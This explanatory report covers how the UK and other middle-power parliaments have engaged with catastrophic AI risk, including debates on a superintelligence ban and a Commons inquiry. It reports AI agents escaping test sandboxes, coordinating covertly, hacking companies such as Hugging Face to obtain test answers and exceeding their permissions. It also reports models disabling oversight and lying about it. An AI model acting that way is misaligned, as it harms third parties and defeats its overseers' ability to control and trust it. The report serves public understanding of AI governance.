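# How middle-power parliaments have engaged with catastrophic AI risk

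## Catastrophic AI risk, middle powers and what a parliament can do

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or irreversible loss of human control, through misuse or its own behaviour. The concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but a serious failure could harm people in any country. Legislators in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Korea therefore answer to voters who face a risk that foreign companies largely control.

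Middle-power parliaments get much of their evidence on catastrophic AI risk from one document. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a regular scientific assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is its second edition, produced with guidance from more than 100 experts. The UK, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Japan and the EU nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers research published before December 2025, so it predates the incidents legislators cited most often in the second half of 2026.

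### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Weapons are the gravest case. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold novices back. The danger of cyberattacks is better documented. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools and little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make misuse harder to stop because developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

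Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A system would need three things for this to happen: the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it enough access and permissions to do damage. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, but researchers worry more about misalignment, where training leaves a model with goals its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one they intended.

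Two other terms come up often in parliamentary debate. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary between bills and statements. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, defines it more loosely as a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. The wording matters much more in a ban than in a speech, because someone must be able to test whether a system is covered by the ban. Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. It features in most arguments that superintelligence could arrive suddenly, since each improvement would speed up the next.

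Lawmakers who want a measurable threshold have often chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would be some 3,000 times higher by 2030. Compute is convenient for a statute because a developer can estimate it before training a model. But better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, so a fixed threshold will miss capable models trained with less compute.

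### The dispute over likelihood and timing

Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

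In February 2026 they themselves judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. The laboratory evidence needs careful interpretation. Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so, but the researchers in that experiment had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs".

The assessment uses four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Progress might stall, leaving systems that are fast but unreliable at tasks that take a person hours. It might slow but still produce useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, systems could complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they could match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The OECD considers all four scenarios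 plausible, so they give legislators very little basis for planning.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate concerns AI's effect on AI research. Participants in a pilot study estimated the probability that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much AI progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%, and estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasts are about the speed of progress, and someone who accepts the higher figure could still think catastrophe unlikely.

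Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave a society exposed. Governments can also read the same assessment selectively. On its web page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) gives cyberattacks, misleading information and labour market effects as its examples of harm, but not loss of control.

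### The incidents of 2026

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own account, describes what happened in July 2026 when the company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it applies to its products, in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, and they obtained some private data. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

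Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later. It made the incident public on 21 July, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*. One OpenAI team had seen agents passing messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July were unaware of its significance.

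The public record also draws on three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent testing organisations, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the episode involved thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages, and that one of the three researchers, Ajeya Cotra, found the agents went on coordinating after they had the answers. OpenAI explains this by saying that many of them believed a correct answer would not be enough to pass. They were wrong about the grading, and the extra intrusions gained them nothing. OpenAI nonetheless called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

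The February assessment said agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, but in July agents kept up a joint effort for more than a week. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, considered how much this changes the assessment. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers two readings of the July events. The default reading is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

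The two documents differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel considers control lost when people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident falls well short of the second definition, because OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day it noticed, but it comes much closer to the first. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the February assessment and co-chairs the UN panel, has pressed the more worried reading. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, he argued that developers admit to catastrophic risks and have no convincing technical answer to them.

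Other developers had similar cases. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that Anthropic's agents had also escaped internal environments and hacked into companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covered four such break-ins. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the real internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. Because Anthropic's own error gave the models internet access, these cases are weaker evidence than OpenAI's about whether agents can defeat containment. They do suggest that agents will continue a task when they should stop. Meta also confirmed a break-in during testing (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company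 during testing*), as did Google (The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Australian legislators had a further case of their own, an OpenAI breach of a health portal.

### Which countries count as middle powers

A middle power is a state with considerable economic and diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. In AI, the term also implies that the country's own companies do not lead in developing the most advanced systems. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, applies the term to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still want to influence how others develop, deploy and govern AI.

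Several middle powers rank high in AI. A 2024 index of 83 states, which Chatham House reproduces, puts the UK fourth, South Korea sixth, Canada eighth and Japan eleventh. They fall behind in developing the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a single training run for such a model costs about $500 million in computing, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

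The UK is the most awkward case. Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Chatham House regards DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss. British law applies to DeepMind's offices and staff, but Alphabet, based in California, has final authority over the company.

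Canada (Cohere), South Korea (LG) and France (Mistral) have AI developers behind the frontier, and Bengio and colleagues list models from all three companies among their examples of general-purpose AI. South Korea's ambitions go further. It announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. Legislators in these countries have to consider what a safety rule would cost a domestic firm. Australia has no comparable developer, so its legislators hardly face this question. The EU, a union of states, is included as a comparison because its members legislate together for one large market.

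### Parliaments, governments and the tools between them

Parliaments pass laws, vote on spending and hold ministers to account. Governments run departments, negotiate with companies and other states, and draft most of the bills that become law. A speech by a member of parliament, or even a unanimous committee report, is not government policy.

The balance of power between government and parliament varies. In the UK, Canada and Australia, ministers sit in parliament and their party usually controls the lower house. Pressure on them therefore comes mostly from the opposition, backbenchers (members without a ministerial post) and the upper house. South Koreans elect their president separately, and the president's party may lack a majority in the National Assembly. In the EU, the European Commission normally proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member governments then amend and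 adopt.

| Tool | How it works | Does it bind the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee inquiry | A group of legislators takes evidence and publishes recommendations | No |
| Summoning witnesses | A committee orders someone to attend or hand over documents | No; it binds the witness, if the witness is in the country |
| Government response | Ministers reply in writing to a committee's report | Ministers must state a position, and need not act |
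| Questions and short debates | Members ask ministers for an answer on the record | No |
| Private member's bill | A legislator who is not a minister proposes a law | Only if it passes, which is rare without government support |
| Amendment | Members change a bill already before them | Yes, if it survives into the final law |
| Budget scrutiny | Members question spending plans and vote on them | The vote does; the questioning does not |

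Committees generally choose their own subjects. In January 2026, Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) was taking evidence on AI and its regulation under a motion its members had adopted the previous September. Committees usually invite witnesses and summon them only if necessary. A summons is less useful for AI than for most subjects because the executives who decide what OpenAI or Anthropic releases mostly live in the United States. By convention, the UK government replies to a committee's report within two months, and the Canadian government has 120 days if the committee asks for a response. Committees can also write to ministers. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of 4 September, the UK science committee cited the escape of OpenAI's agents and asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for an update.

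Parliamentary questions take little effort and can still get a government to state its position. The UK government accepted in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In February 2026, Baroness Berger asked in the House of Lords when superintelligence might arrive, and the minister replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A short debate lets members say more. Lord Fairfax of Cameron used one in January, also on Parallel Parliament, to ask how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, and quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service.

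Parliaments can change the law through bills and amendments. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, has reported on a British legislator's proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI. An MP writing for PoliticsHome instead proposed amending a government cybersecurity bill to add a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. One advantage of amending a government bill is that the government already wants the bill to pass.

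Budget votes are also binding, though members seldom use them to force a change of policy. Defeating a budget in the UK, Canada or Australia would threaten the government's survival. South Korea's National Assembly can cut spending items but needs the government's consent to increase them. In practice, budget scrutiny mostly means asking officials what they spend, for example on an AI safety institute. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, usually without the power to compel companies.

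Even a law may leave ministers to decide whether to regulate. As Rough notes, the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. The government had made none by October 2026.

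## The United Kingdom: calls in Parliament for a ban on superintelligence

In January 2023 two Oxford researchers warned the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that advanced AI might end human life. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student, said superhuman AI was a different class of risk because it "could kill everyone". He compared it to a dog trained with treats, which learns to do whatever earns a treat but can ignore the trainer if it finds the treat cupboard. A system far cleverer than people might likewise seize its source of reward and stop anyone from taking it back. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to their own test did something similar on a very small scale.

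Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, told the same hearing that states might manage advanced AI as they had managed nuclear weapons, if they came to see the two as similarly dangerous. In its interim report that August, the committee listed the "existential challenge" last among twelve challenges that AI posed for policymakers. It asked for a narrowly focused AI bill but did not call for a ban. Rishi Sunak's government did not introduce such a bill. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its manifesto and won the 2024 election, but by January 2026 it had not even published a consultation.

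### The case peers made

Pressure for a ban then grew in the House of Lords, where peers raised superintelligence four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Several thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its help. In the first debate, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called on the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement prohibiting it (Hansard 2026).

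Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked on 26 January how ministers planned to regulate superintelligence. Three days later he opened a debate on an international moratorium. According to Hansard, his main argument was that companies have made superintelligence their explicit goal and that competition makes each feel it must go faster. He noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Hassabis's statement helps the case for a treaty but not for a purely British ban, which would not meet his condition.

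Fairfax said the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited a range of 5% to 20% from reviews of expert opinion. These figures indicate how worried experts are, but there are no similar past events to check them against. Strasburger also said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. This is a stronger argument because it holds even if the estimates are far off.

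Supporters of a moratorium also had to explain why rival states would agree to one. Hunt cited a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He overstated how quickly countries joined it, telling the House that all of them signed within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009. The comparisons are also weaker than they sound, because industry could find substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and chemical weapons had little commercial value. Superintelligence could bring its developers enormous profits, and it is unclear how much of the benefit narrower AI could provide instead.

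Baroness Harding, a Conservative, cited a British precedent. In 1982 ministers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to review the ethics of human embryology. Her committee proposed that research on embryos stop at 14 days, when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days. The rule has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted a similar commission for AI because, in her view, AISI studies how models behave, but nobody is deciding how they should. However, the 14-day limit is easy to apply, and nobody has found an equally clear line for AI.

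### Doubts in the chamber

Several of the sceptics accepted that the danger was real. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they need huge plants that other states can see. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium might hand it to North Korea or al-Qaeda. He preferred heavy spending on checking models and on kill switches, which Britain could then offer to every developer.

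Markham's argument is partly unconvincing. Al-Qaeda could not plausibly be the first to build superintelligence at today's training costs, although better algorithms could change that later. Hunt had also asked for an international moratorium, not a unilateral one. Their more basic disagreement was over whether anyone could control superintelligence. Markham described a race in which the first to build it takes everything, which assumes that the winner can control it. If Hunt is right that nobody can, there is no advantage in finishing first.

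Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. She wanted to require companies to report what they were doing and submit to audit. After talking to colleagues at AISI and the national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the independent crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked ministers to consult on regulating general-purpose systems, including whether to give AISI a legal right to test them. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would fail and preferred to work with countries that had started to regulate. A government could adopt any of these alternatives without first deciding whether superintelligence is near.

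Some peers doubted that superintelligence is near. Baroness Bennett, a Green, said that a growing number of experts think large language models will never reach human-level intelligence unless AI also gains a physical body. According to Hansard, Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the House on 3 February that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Later dates weaken the case for acting quickly, but they weaken the case for Harding's proposal less, because it was meant to settle the rules before the technology arrived.

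### The ministers' replies

Baroness Lloyd of Effra and Lord Leong answered for the government and gave nearly the same replies each time. On 26 January, according to Hansard, Lloyd said that people still dispute what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it. She said the government's approach was to regulate most AI at the point of use through existing bodies. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and Ofcom deals with online services.

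Clement-Jones had already asked Leong whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI has several layers and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. This did not answer the objection, and the Hugging Face break-in strengthened it. No hospital, bank or broadcaster was using OpenAI's agents at the time, so regulation at the point of use could not have covered them.

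Ministers also relied on AISI, which had tested more than 30 models. In an exchange on 3 February in which Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive, Leong told Tarassenko that these tests apply "clear red lines" on matters such as self-replication and deception. But AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release, so crossing one of those lines has no automatic legal consequence. Lloyd argued that close collaboration had given AISI its access and that companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is a fair argument for staying on good terms with companies, but it does not show that they would cooperate less if the law required them to.

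The government's most ambitious argument was that Britain would be safest as a leader in AI, because it matters who builds and influences the models. Lloyd cited a Sovereign AI Unit with more than £500 million to invest in start-ups. That would pay for roughly one training run of a leading model. Leong acknowledged that American companies are the main providers of frontier models. Investment on this scale can buy Britain expertise and perhaps better access, but it gives ministers no say over what an American company trains.

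On 3 February, Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, asked whether the UK might follow California and make developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong did not answer directly. He said the government was doing a lot but must do more, and then talked about start-ups and teaching AI skills to ten million people.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, wanted a much broader law. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators but would not prohibit any type of system. Peers debated it in March 2024, as Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records, but it fell at that year's election. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, but it did not advance beyond that formal introduction before the session ended, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

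Holmes kept pressing for an AI law. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) called for one that was "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused", and on 4 June he opened a short debate on the case for such a law, recorded in Hansard. Leong had said in January that he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything. By 16 July ministers had a bill to offer, but its subject was "regulation for growth", according to the Lords proceedings in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026).

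### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, called for a ban in the Commons on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. He had already argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal. Pinsent Masons reported that he told MPs superintelligent AI in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

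ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the full text as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the clauses described here come from that draft. The definition that Pinsent Masons quoted in September matches the one in the draft except for one plural.

The draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, or to do reckless work that risks producing one. Most of the draft deals with what it calls precursors, because a ban that applied only to the finished system would come too late.

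| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI, and anything else ministers specify | Make designated providers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take set precautions against a material improvement |
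| Accelerants | Automated AI research, the basis of recursive self-improvement | Ban it |

The draft's ban on automated research applies only where an AI system sets or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore comply by having someone approve them before each such stage, and the draft does not specify how careful that person must be.

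Individuals who broke the main prohibitions, including the ban on automated research, could go to prison for life. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Ofcom can already impose fines up to the same maximum under the Online Safety Act. After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would confiscate the model, its data and the hardware, and would normally order them destroyed.

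The home secretary would have wide powers to act well before any prosecution. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model while barring the company from observing. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the home secretary could order a developer to stop work, even if the developer had broken no law. The order could last up to six months and could be renewed.

The draft goes further than most of the speeches in the Lords in two ways. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, had called in January for a ban "unless and until" people know how to control superintelligence. The draft contains no such condition, and a developer could not plead good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code. The main prohibitions also bind the Crown, with no exemption for defence or intelligence. A government programme to train an AI system that breaks into enemy networks by itself could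 therefore be illegal, which would give ministers a reason to resist the bill even if they shared Sobel's fears.

The text also contains a cross-referencing error. The provision setting the fine for ignoring the required precautions cites a subsection about ministers reviewing their own assessment, instead of the one containing the offence, two subsections later. A committee could easily correct this, but the definition would be much harder to settle.

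### Defining superintelligence in law

In the January debate Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said that without a common definition of artificial general intelligence, regulation would always lag behind AI. Superintelligence is at least as hard to define. Tarassenko pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, already counts as superhuman at that one task on the company's own scale. A ban on AI that outperforms people would need to exempt AlphaFold, so it would have to specify how many abilities count and which people to compare the system with.

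Legislators have tried to avoid this problem by describing the harm. Sobel's earlier "kill switch" amendment covered systems that can compromise national security by themselves, escape human oversight and upend international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that uses both approaches. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

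The definition in the draft of Sobel's bill covers an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, so a court would not have to compare the system's mind with a human one. The court also would not have to find that the system wanted to do harm, because the definition requires only the ability to do it.

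This wording could be both too broad and too narrow. Taken literally, it might include a specialised hacking program that evades the police and cripples a power grid, although few people would call that superintelligent. The definition would also be hard to apply before a disaster, when it is most useful, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a system could defeat the armed forces until it had tried.

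In practice, the bill would depend on its precursor rules, which shift the problem of definition to whether a model shows a "material" improvement at, say, hacking. The draft defines a material improvement as one that a qualified expert would consider meaningful. General-purpose models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming. Under the draft, such an improvement would create a presumption that the developer had run a substantial risk of helping to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped, and following the official precautions would help the defence. Even so, a cautious company might decide not to develop its next general-purpose model in Britain, even if nobody thought the model was close to superintelligence. Sobel told MPs that AI promises vast benefits and that superintelligence is different, but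 the draft distinguishes the two less clearly than his speech did.

### What a British ban would reach

Under the draft, an offence could take place only in the UK. Work would count as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happened there. That could include a model that Google DeepMind's London staff design and train on American servers. Alphabet could respond by moving those staff abroad. A company working wholly abroad would commit no offence and could legally ignore an order from the home secretary to stop.

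Since most frontier development happens elsewhere, the ban would do little by itself to protect people in Britain from superintelligence. Its supporters regard it as a first step, and the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject. Hunt had argued that Britain could lead as it did on embryo research, where early rules became a competitive advantage. But the ban would be a meaningful concession to rivals only because it would cover DeepMind, since Britain does little other frontier development.

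Other parts of the draft would be useful whether or not the ban worked, and they would not require a court to decide what superintelligence is. Ministers could push for a treaty without a ban. The records that data centres would have to keep might matter most, because the government could use them to see which companies, including foreign ones, were using large amounts of computing power in Britain.

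### The letter and the second reading

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Goldsmith and Baroness Foster, who had both spoken in the January debates, also signed. The signatories came from several parties but made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Sobel wrote for PoliticsHome that more than 125 parliamentarians had backed a broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, so regulation appears to have more support in Parliament than a ban.

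The government said the bill was not the right approach. However, on the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring targeted action on national security risks.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth among 28 private members' bills that day. The Commons sits for five hours on these Fridays, and the first few bills usually take up all the time. After that, a single MP can block any remaining bill by calling "object", and government whips routinely do so when ministers oppose a bill. Sobel's bill almost certainly went no further, and UK Parliament did not list it for Friday 4 December. Sobel can name another date while the session lasts, but the bill would again be behind others on the list and would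 face the same objection unless ministers changed their minds.

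## The United Kingdom: the Commons inquiry into AI safety and the government's answer

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The government has acted on deepfakes. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The government has not introduced a bill on the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, mentioned such a law but did not name a bill. At the start of December 2026 there was still no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international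 agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same week OpenAI admitted its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities against a harsher geopolitical climate. He gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, and two Commons committees soon began asking how the new minister would use it.

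Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to him on 4 September. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she asked what the break-in meant for Britain's AI safety framework, what duties companies had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also raised the position of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI, and planned to stay there while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

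Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he said "We will legislate wherever necessary", which commits the government to legislation only once someone decides it is necessary. His language about the technology had changed more than his policy. In January a minister had told peers that people still disputed whether superintelligence was achievable, while Narayan now spoke of crossing the threshold into the age of superintelligence.

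Narayan took his historical model from 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. An Act of Parliament allowed the inspectors to enter a mill without its owner's consent. The comparison is awkward for the government because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical experts but no Act to enforce.

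### Testing by consent

Because AISI has no statutory powers, it cannot demand a model or require a developer to report an incident. On 9 September Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would now review frontier AI. On the same day Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. Both decisions were lawful, because testing is voluntary and a developer can choose who tests each of its models.

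Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the withheld model. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Ministers had argued in January that close collaboration gave AISI its access. Anthropic collaborated with AISI and still says it values the relationship, so good relations alone do not secure access to every model.

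The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, had described the weakness in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised the institute's report as saying that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but that this was not connected to regulatory action. The institute wanted a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm.

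Such a regulator would probably be popular. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cited a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported one and three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers. About 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. Such near-unanimous support suggests that people did not have to weigh the power against any drawbacks, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

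### The hearing of 13 October

Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence and published its letters to them on 22 September. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the questions the committee had for them. Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require testing? Would they accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing? What would prevent competition from driving safety standards down?

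The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) records that it heard three panels in one afternoon, an hour apart. The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI; the AI researcher Aengus Lynch; and Geoffrey Irving, who had until recently been AISI's chief scientist. Irving has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet, according to The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

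Kokotajlo told the MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, City AM). He had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would act responsibly as it pursued superintelligence. He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous", and pointed out that the choice of word doesn't change whether the technology is dangerous.

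Both men left OpenAI in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that its culture might have changed since, so their testimony is weak evidence of how the company handled its agents in July 2026. The claim about unpublished forecasts matters more to a legislature than the remarks about tone, because Parliament, AISI and the international scientific assessments depend heavily on what developers publish. If companies hold back their more worrying work, the published record will look more reassuring than it should.

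The committee then put this evidence to the second panel: Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, for Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI; Owen Larter for Google DeepMind; and Rob Sherman for Meta. Booth-Smith, Duff Gordon and Sherman all run policy teams, so their job is to deal with governments. The next day, in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the session had shown "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe".

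Byrne was launching an inquiry and so had a reason to make the session sound dramatic. But if the four companies did disagree over the rules, ministers cannot expect the industry to agree on a position they could adopt as policy. Such a disagreement would also weaken any claim that developers find regulation itself unacceptable. By December Anthropic was advocating a law it had designed, which included a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, while resisting the same committee's request for documents.

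AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared last, with Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, who oversees science and innovation at the business department. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". This part of his account is credible because Narayan had written much the same to him three weeks earlier, though more diplomatically.

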